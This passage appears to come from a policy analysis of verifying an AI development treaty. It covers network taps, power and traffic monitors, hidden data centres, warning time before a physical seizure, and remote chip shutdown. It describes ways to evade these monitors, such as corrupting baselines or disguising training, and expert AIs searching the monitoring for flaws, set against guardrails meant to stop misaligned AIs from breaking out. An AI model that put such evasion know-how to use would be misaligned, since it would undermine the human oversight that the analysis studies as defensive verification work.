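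Cankaya proposes, in part, sealing groups of servers so that all communication passes through a tap. Guards and sensors would watch the sealed area, and inspectors would check the equipment at random. Cankaya does not think anyone can block every hidden channel, and aims to keep such channels too slow for large-scale work. Inspectors could also compare the work the chips could have done with the work recorded. But chips that run AI models for customers often leave much of their computing capacity idle, so even an honest operator would have a lot of unused capacity to explain.

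Breakouts are particularly hard for taps to catch, because the work can stay inside the sealed area until it is finished. For inference, the sealed groups could be as small as a few hundred chips, which is too few for a fast intelligence explosion, and groups working together would have to communicate through the taps. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so the sealed area may have to cover the whole training cluster, unless the taps can handle much heavier traffic within it. Plan A allows licensed training again from 2030, so its inspectors could not rely on small sealed groups alone.

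### Faster alarms from power and network traffic

Electrical measurements can reveal some kinds of forbidden work without any records from the operator. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. The monitoring software learned to recognise the declared work and raised an alarm at anything else. On the test day, the chip trained a model in 188 short bursts hidden among ordinary requests. The software detected all 188, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. The trained model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts how the work is hidden to evade the software.

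The monitor depends on a good recording of normal work. When Kimpson left the chip's idle state out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice that immediately. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors can test for this by running some training themselves to see whether the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted recording.

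*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested a similar probe on a wider range of work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of computing unrelated to AI. The software distinguished training from everything else with 97 percent accuracy. The paper also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of the four, a detector that had learned from the other disguises caught at least 99 percent of the training.

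Fitting a probe to every chip in a large data centre would be a big job, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a single power meter for a whole site. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training within five minutes. Its false-alarm rate was 1 percent for each five-minute window, or about three false alarms a day.

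The best disguise tested hid the training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute windows, but over a full day the meter caught at least 87 percent of these runs, with a much lower false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale tests, disguised training took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. A day's delay is reasonable in 2033 but could be too long in 2040. These results come from a model of a data centre's power use, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

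Training also produces much more network traffic than inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a monitor for two machines with four chips between them. Training sent about a gigabyte a second between the machines, roughly 100,000 times more than the 10 kilobytes sent during inference. The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, and a separate alarm went off if more than 2 gigabytes crossed in an hour. A training method in which the machines communicate rarely cut the traffic a hundredfold but still set off the alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin stress that their monitor is software running on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily fake the readings. A physical limit on the connection would be safer. They estimate that a cap of one megabyte a second would make large training runs impractically slow, which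 would prevent the violation as well as revealing it.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors can check, now or in the near future, how compute is split between training and inference. They would need to know more than that to detect a breakout. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is mostly inference with a little training, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not know whether their limits would stop it. AI researchers could also spend days designing a better system before training it. In that case, a power or traffic alarm might come within minutes of the start of training, but much of the breakout would already be over.

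### Data centres that nobody declared

These instruments are useful only in places inspectors know about. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips assumes that investigators could trace those outside the giant data centres through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, quotes a related estimate from the project that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". That is between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of the scenario's world total of 200 million. The post says the team had differing intuitions about covert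 projects and remains very uncertain.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that investigators could detect most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner made no effort to hide them. If the owner did try to hide them, investigators could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Five sites of 100,000 would be enough for Plan A's hypothetical 500,000-chip project. On their own, hidden sites of this size are a slow-developing threat, but they could help a state prepare a breakout in its declared data centres.

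### How much of the system exists

By late 2026, engineers had built and tested parts of this system but not the whole. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean and Amodo Design have both prototyped physical network taps. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use similar equipment, and Cankaya considers the research on high-speed hashing mostly done. Other parts are less developed. For example, the system needs a device that strips hidden signals out of network traffic, and nobody has yet built one with its logic fixed in hardware, as a treaty would probably require. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya asks whether the signal inside a training cluster would still be strong enough after a tap had split it, and whether factories could make enough taps in time, and recommends starting with a demonstration for inference only.

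Amodo has also published a progress report on Plan A's own scheme, which uses taps and re-runs in much the same way. The report divides the remaining engineering into 17 parts. Amodo graded four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track, according to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for the scheme. The security of the machines that do the re-runs was not on track, and work on a system for reproducing inference exactly had not started. Alexander's estimate that the equipment could be ready in one to two years therefore depends on a lot of work speeding up.

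A non-specialist who reviewed the scheme in public raised a more basic problem, which is that even if a re-run proves that the declared program ran, inspectors must still decide whether that program was allowed. A cheat could write it to obscure its purpose. One of the plan's authors replied that only approved code and approved model weights would be allowed to run, so inspectors could compare the program with a list. That is a good answer for the ordinary work of serving customers, but it is less helpful for research, where people constantly write new code and somebody has to decide whether to approve it.

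The reviewer also worried that a machine the rival trusts could leak the operator's algorithms and its users' private data. The author agreed this could be a problem and added that the default version of Plan A makes much of this information public anyway.

They also discussed wiping the servers' memory at intervals, so that an operator could not build up forbidden work there. In an early test by Amodo, a provable wipe took about 24 hours for one rack of servers and left a large amount of storage unwiped. The author was surprised by the figure and suggested keeping permanent storage outside the racks, which might reduce the time to about 43 minutes. The difference matters for a fast breakout, because operators could not wipe their servers every few hours if each wipe took a day, but they might if it took 43 minutes. The rest of the discussion was about how much the scheme would slow forbidden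 training, and neither person estimated how soon an alarm would come.

### Expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses

Plan A would have millions of expert-level AIs, and eventually billions. A state planning a breakout could order some of them to search the monitoring system for flaws. Cankaya points out that a state could build a replica of the equipment, practise attacks on it in secret, and then use only those that had worked reliably. A hidden site would be a good place to do this, and it would need far less compute than a declared data centre.

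Plan A has several guardrails against dangerous behaviour by these AIs. According to Astral Codex Ten, AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Skilled people, and AIs playing the part of misaligned ones, would constantly attack the security to find weak points. Developers would keep the AIs' written reasoning readable and measure how good they were at hacking, to make sure they could not break out of the data centres.

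These guardrails mainly exist to contain AIs that act against their owners' wishes. They are weaker when the owner gives the orders, since a cheating government could pressure its own companies and human monitors. Foreign AIs and random sampling would still be a serious obstacle inside a declared data centre, because the search for flaws would leave records. They would not help at a site that no foreign inspector knew about.

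Cankaya's reply to this worry is that a state which has to stay hidden is much easier to deter than one that can attack openly. The argument comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who call such a cheater a covert adversary. Cheating doesn't pay if:

chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

If a state would lose four times as much from getting caught as it expected to gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 25 percent is enough to deter it. The monitoring can be far from perfect, because inspectors need to catch the cheater only once. With a 10 percent chance of detection each day, a secret project has a 96 percent chance of getting caught within a month. A cheater who disabled the taps would have to keep sending the rival hashes that looked genuine, since the rival would be alerted if they suddenly stopped. Inspectors could also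 search old records again years later with better software.

These points are strongest against a long secret project. A state attempting a breakout only has to stay hidden until its lead is decisive, and by then its rival may no longer be able to punish it. Records that expose the cheating a year later would come too late, so the formula should count only detection early enough to allow a response. In 2033 the inspectors would have days to spare and could deter a cheater with fairly modest equipment. On the 2040 figures they would have no time, so they would have to catch the preparations. A covert adversary would have to hide those too, and they might take months and involve many people.

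### From an alarm to proof

An alarm shows a mismatch but does not prove that a government has cheated. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If a re-run gives a different answer from the recorded one, the operator may have been doing other work, but an equipment fault or a logging mistake would look the same. A missing record is more serious because the operator agreed to keep it, and Cankaya counts that as failing the check outright. If the three sets of machines in the sealed cluster produce different results, they release no result and an investigation begins.

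With enough chips, even a very good monitor would produce a great many false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one during 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. A single alarm is weak evidence for a rate, but any system of this size would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for patterns, such as thousands of chips changing their behaviour together. A fast breakout would probably create such a pattern because it needs so many chips.

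Repeated sampling can also rule out chance quickly. Suppose equipment at a compliant site produces one mismatch in every 100,000 records, and monitors check 300 records an hour. Two or more mismatches in the same hour would then happen by accident about once in 25 years. If 1 percent of the records were illicit, monitors would have an 80 percent chance of seeing two or more mismatches within the first hour. That would be strong evidence of a violation, but only if faults are independent of each other. A bad software update could produce thousands of mismatches in a few minutes without anybody breaking the agreement.

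Inspectors need the operator's logs and records to tell a bad update from a breakout, and a cheating operator has a strong incentive to hand them over slowly. Cankaya wants the two sides to use testing to learn which faults are common, and to agree in advance on a series of steps in which the operator reveals progressively more until the cause is clear. Each step would need a strict deadline. Otherwise, the operator could use up the 24 hours allowed for confirmation in the 3.5-day example just by promising to investigate, and the rival's government would have to decide whether to act on an unexplained alarm.

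## How much warning would a physical takeover give?

Soldiers or police seizing a data centre are much easier to notice than hidden computation, but the owner may have far less time to act after noticing them. Even the fast breakouts calculated for 2040 last for hours, while armed men can walk from a gate to a control room in minutes. Warning time ends when the owner can no longer destroy or disable the chips, which could happen as soon as the attackers hold the control room, even if guards are still fighting elsewhere on the site.

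Preparations such as a mobilisation or an airlift, or an intelligence report about a planned takeover, can give a state days or weeks of warning, but a military exercise produces many of the same signs. Signs at the site itself, such as a cut fence, failed cameras or staff who stop answering, are harder to mistake for something harmless but may give only minutes of warning.

| Source | What it can show | How often it reports | Main weakness |
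|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and intercepted messages | Plans and orders | Irregularly | A careful attacker says little |
| Optical satellites | Camps, convoys, aircraft, changes to a site | From several times a day to every few days | They need daylight and a clear sky |
| Radar satellites | Large vehicles, ships and aircraft | About as often as optical satellites | Their images are harder to interpret |
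| Fence sensors and cameras | People entering the site | Continuously | Police or insiders can let attackers in |
| Staff and inspectors | Threats, new orders, unusual visitors | Whenever they can call out | The host can detain or expel them |
| An automatic status signal | That the site is still connected | Every few seconds or minutes | Ordinary faults also interrupt it |

Lost contact with a site is the fastest sign of a takeover, but it is ambiguous. Suppose an owner has 100 sites abroad and each loses its connection by accident twice a year, for an hour at a time. The owner would see about four outages a week, and two sites would be offline together by chance four or five times a year. If twenty sites lost contact in the same hour, they would almost certainly have a common cause, but it could be a power failure or a damaged cable.

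The expulsion or recall of inspectors is harder to explain away. Under Plan A, Chinese inspectors would work at the American data centres in Mongolia. China would suspect a breakout if the Americans expelled them, and the Americans should suspect a capture if China suddenly called them home. Such signs can come early. In May 1967 Egypt told the United Nations to remove its peacekeepers from Sinai, less than three weeks before war with Israel began. But a government that wanted surprise would leave its inspectors in place until its troops arrived.

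### What satellites show of a data centre

A trained analyst can identify features such as a data centre's main halls, electrical substations, gas turbines, rows of backup generators and cooling towers in satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts can also see roads, entrances and vehicles, but not the chips or who is giving the orders inside.

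For this reason, the study finds satellite images better for following construction than activity at a finished site. It tracked a 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. Once a data centre is running, its appearance changes little. Cars outside suggest that staff are at work, but the car park would look much the same if they had started taking orders from someone else.

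The study used eight publicly available images of Ajman from May 2024 to November 2025. The gaps between them ranged from 13 days to more than five months, which is short enough to follow construction but too long to track troops. Governments can get images far more often, since some commercial companies photograph a chosen place at least daily. Cloud is a bigger obstacle than price. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, a negligible amount for a state protecting a data centre.

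A rough formula gives the chance of catching a force on the move, if it travels for less time than the gap between passes:

chance of a useful image = (hours on the move ÷ hours between passes) × chance of a clear view

If a satellite passes once a day and half its images are clear, a convoy that drives for ten hours has a 21 percent chance of appearing in a clear image before it arrives. A helicopter force that flies for one hour has a 2 percent chance, which rises to 17 percent with a pass every three hours. The satellite's owner would still need time to receive and examine the image. Satellites are much more likely to capture preparations, because troops who gather in camps stay visible for longer. One image a day for four days would give a 94 percent chance of at least one clear view of a camp, assuming each day's weather is independent.

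Heat sensors may help to check whether a silent site is still running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests that such images could show the heat from a data centre's walls, chillers and substations, though it did not test this. A site that had gone cold would have stopped computing, but the heat would not change if a captor kept the chips running.

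### Pristina airport, June 1999

The war in Kosovo ended in June 1999 with an agreement that NATO peacekeepers would enter the province from Macedonia. Russia wanted its own sector, but NATO had refused. On 11 June about 200 Russian soldiers left their peacekeeping posts in Bosnia and drove across Serbia towards the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital.

Russian commanders had been preparing in secret since early May. The head of Russia's paratroopers later told a newspaper that the main difficulty had been hiding the preparations (Kaiser and Hoffman, *Secret Russian Troop Deployment Thwarted*, 1999). NATO therefore had almost no early warning. *White House stunned by move* (Dejevsky, 1999) reports that the Russians notified the military command in Bosnia only hours before the column left.

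NATO's headquarters confirmed at 10:30 am on 11 June that the Russian column was moving. The column entered Pristina at 1:30 the next morning, according to Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked*, so NATO had about 15 hours' warning. (Prospect dates the departure from Bosnia to 10 June, a day earlier than most accounts.) Adrian Freer, a British brigadier who dealt with the Russians at the airport, confirmed in Prishtina Insight's *British Brigadier Recalls ‘World War Three’ Moment in Kosovo* that NATO had known they were coming.

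Those hours were not enough. The Russian government assured Washington that the column would stop before Kosovo, and American officials repeated the assurance on television. The column drove into Pristina anyway, and Dejevsky reported that White House officials refused to believe it until they read dispatches from American journalists there.

NATO also had troops ready. Its supreme commander, Wesley Clark, ordered British and French paratroopers to take the airport first, and the British waited beside their helicopters for most of the afternoon. But national governments could veto orders to their own soldiers, and several did, as Fox described in *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps* (1999). They had also delayed the main advance by 24 hours because some contingents, particularly the Americans, were not ready. The first British troops flew into Kosovo at 5 a.m. on 12 June, three and a half hours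 after the Russians had reached Pristina.

Even then, Washington did not know who had ordered the move. In *Memo and Points for Phone Call with Yeltsin*, Kaufman (1999) told the White House that Russia's prime minister denied that President Yeltsin had authorised it, while a Kremlin official hinted that he had. Kaufman thought Yeltsin might have ordered the preparations in a way that would let him deny it later. An owner whose data centre was seized by a neighbour's troops could receive the same mixture of denial, apology and promises to withdraw. The time it spent sorting through these would give the captors longer to secure the machines.

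NATO was more successful at stopping reinforcements. Western analysts concluded that Russia meant to fly in enough men to make a force of at least 1,000, and Hungary briefly gave six transport aircraft permission to cross its territory. Under American pressure, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria then closed their airspace to the flights. Within two weeks the British were supplying the stranded Russians with food and water. But NATO never removed them. DVIDS's *U.S.-Russia Agree on Kosovo Role* outlines the settlement, which put Russian troops in charge of the airfield's security. They stayed until 2003.

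### Crimea, February 2014

The United States had much more warning before Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine. Michael Flynn, the head of its Defense Intelligence Agency, said in MPR News' *U.S. knew of 'imminent' move in Crimea, top official says* (2014) that his agency had given "very solid reporting" for seven to ten days beforehand. Military satellites had spotted troops gathering within reach of the peninsula. Yet the attack surprised American analysts, who had intercepted no conversations about an invasion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by SiliconANGLE (2014).

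On 26 February, American intelligence agencies called Crimea a flashpoint and warned that Russia could act there "with little additional warning", a spokesman says in Kube's *U.S. Spy Agencies Deny Failure on Crimea Seizure*. Before dawn the next day, about 50 armed men took the regional parliament and government buildings. In WTOP's *DNI Clapper*, Senator John McCain calls the episode a massive intelligence failure, which James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, denies. The agencies had correctly described what Russia could do but did not know whether or when it would act.

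Part of the reason was a snap inspection of 150,000 troops, which Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, ordered on 26 February. *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine* (Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues, 2017) explains that Russia had held such drills frequently since 2013, so this one was not unusual in itself. The drill gave cover to about 40 transport aircraft, many of which carried units to a base just east of Crimea. Kofman and colleagues also infer that Russia had planned the covert operation but had not decided to annex Crimea long in advance, in which case intercepted communications could not have revealed that decision much earlier.

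Männik (2014), in *Russia’s attack on Crimea*, gives the sequence in hours and days:

- Russian forces gathered in and around Crimea three to four days before the attack.
- They installed a friendly government and controlled or closed the routes into the peninsula within 24 hours.
- Their first reinforcements arrived 30 to 40 hours after the attack began.
- They had cordoned off every Ukrainian military unit within seven days.

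There were earlier signs. Ukraine's parliament dates Russia's first breach of the rules on troop movements in Crimea to 20 February, a week before the seizure, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Why the Russo-Ukrainian War Started Already in February 2014*. On 24 February, Russian armoured vehicles drove into the main square of Sevastopol, the port where Russia leased a naval base.

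Ukraine did not respond in time, though it had between 15,000 and 18,800 personnel on the peninsula, more than Russia had at the start. Its president had just fled, and its defence minister thought that only 1,500 to 2,000 of those personnel would obey an order to fight. Ukraine did scramble fighter aircraft on 28 February, which deterred Russia from sending more helicopters, but 11 had already crossed.

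Security cameras may not show a data centre's owner that a takeover is under way. When Russian soldiers posing as a local militia took over the parliament, cameras at the entrance filmed local police helping them in. An owner watching a similar scene at its data centre would see police talking to unknown men at the gate, and would have to guess whether the men were there to protect the site.

### Hostomel airport, February 2022

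Ukraine had months of warning before Russia's full invasion in 2022. American and British officials published intelligence about the Russian build-up on Ukraine's borders. In January the director of the CIA, William Burns, told President Volodymyr Zelensky that Russia planned to seize the airport at Hostomel, just outside Kyiv, and fly in troops to take the capital. Some allied governments still doubted that Russia would invade.

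The invasion began before dawn on 24 February. Later that morning, helicopters carried 200 to 300 Russian airborne troops to Hostomel airport, so the start of the invasion gave its defenders a few hours' warning at most. The airport was weakly held despite the CIA's earlier tip, because the brigade based there had sent most of its combat troops east. A few hundred National Guard soldiers fought the landing and then withdrew, so Russia controlled the airport within hours of arriving.

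Other Ukrainian units shelled the runway and counterattacked the same day. The transport aircraft meant to bring the main Russian force did not land. Russian armoured columns from Belarus took the airport the next day, but by then Ukraine had damaged the runway too badly for Russia to use it for an airbridge.

An owner of AI chips could succeed without keeping its data centre, as long as the chips stop working before the attacker controls them. A small guard force that delays the attacker could be enough, if the owner uses the delay to destroy the chips instead of waiting for rescue.

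### American sites in Mongolia, Chinese sites in Canada

The 3.5-day response in the earlier example would have been far too slow at Pristina. In Crimea it would have fitted within Flynn's seven to ten days, and just about within the three to four days during which Russia's forces gathered, but only if the owner had begun responding at an ambiguous sign. If it had waited for an unmistakable one, it would have had hours or less in all three cases.

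Destroying the chips at the first ambiguous sign would also be unwise. Suppose a neighbour holds six large exercises a year within reach of the data centres and, once in 30 years, uses one as cover for an attempted capture. The owner would face 179 harmless exercises for every dangerous one. Friedman warns that exposed sites create "use-it-or-lose-it pressures" and could lead to rapid destruction during a false alarm. Long warning is more useful for steps the owner can reverse, such as waking the people who would have to decide, asking the neighbour for an explanation and doubling the guard. Those steps let the owner respond faster if the short warning comes.

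Geography would make the short warning even shorter in Mongolia, which borders only China and Russia. If an American data centre there stood 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, a Chinese column moving at 40 kilometres an hour would arrive in five hours and helicopters in about one. American troops in South Korea are roughly 2,000 kilometres from Ulaanbaatar, the Mongolian capital, or two and a half hours by transport aircraft. But they would have to cross Chinese or Russian airspace, and either country could refuse, including China as the attacker. At Pristina, three countries stranded a Russian force by refusing overflights, though they had no troops in the race themselves.

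The other is Russia, which could try to take the American sites for itself. Plan A's two-sided arrangement does not provide for that. The American owner would have to watch two borders, and a military column from the north would not necessarily mean China had broken the deal.

A Chinese rescue force would have even further to go. Vancouver is about 8,500 kilometres from Beijing, more than ten hours by transport aircraft, and the United States and Canada jointly defend the airspace there. American troops would only need to drive across the border, probably with the Canadian government's help. In Plan A's scenario, the two countries act together.

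The two owners would get different amounts of warning. Much of southern Mongolia is open, dry country with little traffic, so a military column would stand out. The border between the United States and Canada is one of the busiest in the world, and the two countries' armies train together, so China would constantly see movements that looked suspicious.

The rival is close to the sites by design, because this makes its threat to destroy them believable. But being close also lets the rival reach the sites quickly, unless the agreement treats missiles and aircraft differently from ground troops.

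### Barring the owner's forces

Forethought suggests that an owner should have no military presence near its data centres or the country that hosts them. This is meant to deal with breakout, in which the cheating state might fly in troops to defend the buildings. If those troops had to come from far away, the rival could destroy the data centres before they arrived.

Such a ban would also improve warning, because the rival could treat any transport aircraft heading for the host country as a violation without needing to know what they were for. Without a ban, the aircraft might have a permitted reason to be there, such as carrying supplies, relieving a garrison or taking part in an exercise.

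In a capture, though, the ban would help the attacker. The rival is next door, so it would not need a base in the host country, but the owner would have given up the guards who might delay it. A ban on only heavy weapons and large units would be better, since it could allow each site a small guard force whose numbers the rival's inspectors check. If deciding to destroy the chips and destroying them took an hour in total, the guards would have to hold the important rooms for that hour. This force could not fight off a neighbouring army long enough for the owner to finish a breakout, except perhaps a very fast one.

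Banning forces "anywhere near the country" would also require the United States to give up much more than China. China has no bases near Canada. The United States has tens of thousands of troops in South Korea and Japan, which a strict reading might cover. They are there for reasons unrelated to data centres, and neither ally would welcome their departure. A ban that covered only the host country would be much easier to agree on. In Mongolia it would be almost as effective, because American reinforcements would have to cross Chinese or Russian airspace anyway.

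The agreement could also limit where the neighbour keeps its forces. Capturing a data centre takes ground troops and helicopters, while missiles are enough to destroy one. China could therefore keep missiles within range of the American sites but move its ground forces and transport helicopters back from the border, and the United States could do the same along the Canadian border. Ground forces 300 kilometres back would need an extra seven and a half hours at 40 kilometres an hour, and satellites would have a better chance of spotting them. The missiles could still destroy the sites as quickly as before. Kokotajlo expects the rival to respond to a breakout by moving in to annex the sites, which this arrangement would prevent or at least slow down.

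Both governments would find such a limit awkward. It would restrict where they could station troops on their own territory, and each would want to inspect the other's bases to check compliance. But without the limit, the warning time for a capture depends mostly on how close the neighbour chooses to keep its army.

### Takeover by the host government

A host government could seize a data centre without crossing a border. Its police already patrol the roads around the site, its courts can give orders to the operator, and it controls the power supply and the airport. The seizure might therefore involve no mobilisation or airlift, which are the main sources of long warning.

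Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 is a precedent for a physical takeover with no short-term warning. The last British troops left their base beside the canal that June, under an agreement with Egypt. Six weeks later, on 26 July, President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced in a speech that Egypt was nationalising the Anglo-French company that ran the canal. Egyptian teams listening for a code word in the speech took over the company's offices while he was still talking. British and French troops did not land until November, more than three months later.

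The closest current parallel to the proposed sites is in the Gulf. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and that November the US Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the UAE. Companies go there partly for speed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime, and finds that large projects move fastest in the United States and the UAE. Such large losses give companies a strong reason to accept some political risk.

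Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes that risk. Local law may let the host government compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. If much of the American AI industry depended on foreign sites, their hosts could use that dependence as leverage in a dispute, and moving out would be slow and expensive. No agreement with a host can guarantee a building's physical safety either. In March 2026, for example, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the region.

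A takeover that began with a legal order would be hard to detect from outside. Local managers might receive the order in private and be told to keep it secret. The fence would be intact and the status signal would still arrive on time. Much depends on who runs the site, as Brookings points out. American staff would probably report an order to hand over the passwords. At Ajman, where a local company owns and operates the building, an American customer might learn of a change in control only when its access stopped working.

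No Gulf government is publicly known to have seized an American AI data centre, and one would have good reasons not to now. The UAE and Saudi Arabia want more American chips, and a seizure would end the supply. They also rely on the United States for much of their defence. A host under Plan A would have similar reasons for restraint, since it would profit from the sites. But Mongolia sells most of its exports to China and could not count on American troops being able to reach it. It would struggle to refuse a Chinese demand to take over the American data centres.

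The owner could get some warning of this by keeping its own employees in the control rooms and having them report at fixed times, with an agreed signal for duress. Sending the reports over a link outside the host's telephone network would make them harder to suppress. Satellites could provide evidence later, if the host began to remove equipment. Brookings notes that ordinary data centre chips such as Nvidia's H100 are small enough to smuggle, but emptying a large site would take many lorries.

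Continue messages would protect the owner from only some hosts. If Mongolia seized the American data centres on its own, China could withhold its messages and the chips would stop. If Mongolia acted for China, China would keep sending the messages because it wanted the chips itself.

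## How quickly could chips be switched off or destroyed?

The 3.5-day example allowed 12 hours for destroying the chips. A missile fired from across a border could reach a data centre in minutes, while a chip that needs "continue" messages to keep running might run for another day after the last one. The time needed depends on the method, the number of sites and whether the threatened state must destroy the chips or only stop them.

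### How long a chip runs after its last permission

A rival can't rely on sending chips an order to switch off, because the owner could block the order by unplugging the cable. Continue messages avoid this problem because the chips need them to keep running, so unplugging the cable would also stop the chips.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip design that works this way. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a random number and sends it to whoever holds the signing key, which under MACD would be the rival government. The rival sends back a signed permission that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance, which the chip uses up as it works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing some simple but essential job, such as routing data, and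 the chip can no longer compute properly. The owner can't reuse a permission, because each request contains a different number. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

The delay depends on how long each permission lasts (its validity period). Suppose permissions last 24 hours and chips renew them only when they run out. After the rival stops sending new permissions, a chip that has just renewed runs for another 24 hours, while one that was about to renew stops almost immediately. If renewals are spread evenly over the day, chips run for another 12 hours on average, but the last ones to stop run for the full 24.

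By the AI Futures Project's fivefold rule, losing half the chips slows progress by less than half. An owner that kept moving its work to the chips still running would therefore get about 14 hours' worth of full-speed progress before the last one stopped. Fourteen hours is as long as the entire intelligence explosion in the 2040 calculation, and more than half of the 25 hours calculated for the United States alone. Six-hour permissions would reduce the 14 hours to about three and a half.

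Shorter permissions also make honest owners more vulnerable to a broken cable. To survive an interruption, chips have to renew before the old permission runs out. If each new message resets the clock:

outage the chips always survive = validity period − time between renewals

The chips will also run for at least this long after the rival deliberately stops sending, because they can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a fault.

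| Validity period | Time between renewals | Outage always survived | Average run after the last message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 6 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | None | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 hours | 23.5 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 6.5 days |

In the earlier example of an owner with 100 foreign sites, each site lost its connection for an hour twice a year. With one-hour permissions, all 200 of those faults would cause shutdowns, while with six-hour permissions none would. Petrie recommends permissions that last for days, so that operators have time to restore contact by satellite or even carry the messages in on a storage device. That is sensible if the aim is to make stolen chips useless, but a switch that takes days would be too slow for the breakouts calculated for 2040.

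A second link would help more than a longer permission. If a site had two links that each failed for two hours a year, and the failures were unrelated, both would be down at once for less than two seconds a year on average. But a war or a large power failure could cut both.

The rival could also stop sending messages at the first serious alarm, before confirming a breakout, because it can undo this step by sending them again. In the 3.5-day example, it notices the breakout after 12 hours. With 24-hour permissions, the last chips would stop at hour 36, just as the rival finished confirming the breakout, and it could spend the next 36 hours deciding whether to destroy the chips while they were all switched off. The breakout would have had 36 hours of computing instead of 84. With one-hour permissions, it would have had 13 hours, slightly less than it needs in 2040. But every false alarm that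 led to this step would interrupt an honest data centre's work, and the owner might regard that as a breach of the agreement.

The two governments would also have to agree on what happens to a chip without a valid permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for a complete shutdown or operation at reduced capacity. Reduced capacity would disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on the chips less than a shutdown would, but the owner could still break out, though more slowly. If the chips ran at a tenth of their capacity, the 14-hour explosion would take about 70 hours.

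### Controls on chips in late 2026

No company is publicly known to sell AI chips that need a foreign government's permission to run. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described chips with an operating licence as a proposal, which CNAS had made in 2024. Some of the kill switches already on sale are meant to protect a company from its own software. One from the software company Salesforce, for example, lets a customer halt an AI agent and block the credentials it needs. A government that wanted its AI to keep working would not use it.

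Customers also have reasons to refuse such chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. Under MACD, both governments would have to demand the feature that worried the regulator.

Some existing chips could probably get a basic version through an update to their firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip. Petrie (2024) points out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that the H100 already checks that its firmware comes from Nvidia and blocks a return to older versions. The paper estimates roughly three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, with deployment possible within a year. Controls built into the hardware would take two to four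 years.

The firmware version is poorly suited to a fast response. The paper's example licence lets a chip run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which is nearly six days at two billion cycles a second, about the top speed of an H100. A chip also has to record which licences it has used, and it may have secure memory for only tens or hundreds of entries. With room for 100 licences over a five-year life, each would have to last about 18 days. The chip could instead request a fresh permission each time, as in the newer design, but this makes the system more complex. Owners might also save up unused licences. Petrie suggests the authority could ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

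An owner with physical access to its chips might be able to disable these controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says firmware controls could arrive relatively quickly but might not withstand tampering by well-resourced actors. Under MACD the owner is a state, which may have its own chip designers and can keep the chips for years. Even Petrie's hardware design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Petrie considers a state that tries this openly a harder case. Thousands of security blocks should still help, because the owner would need to get past most of them without damaging the chip.

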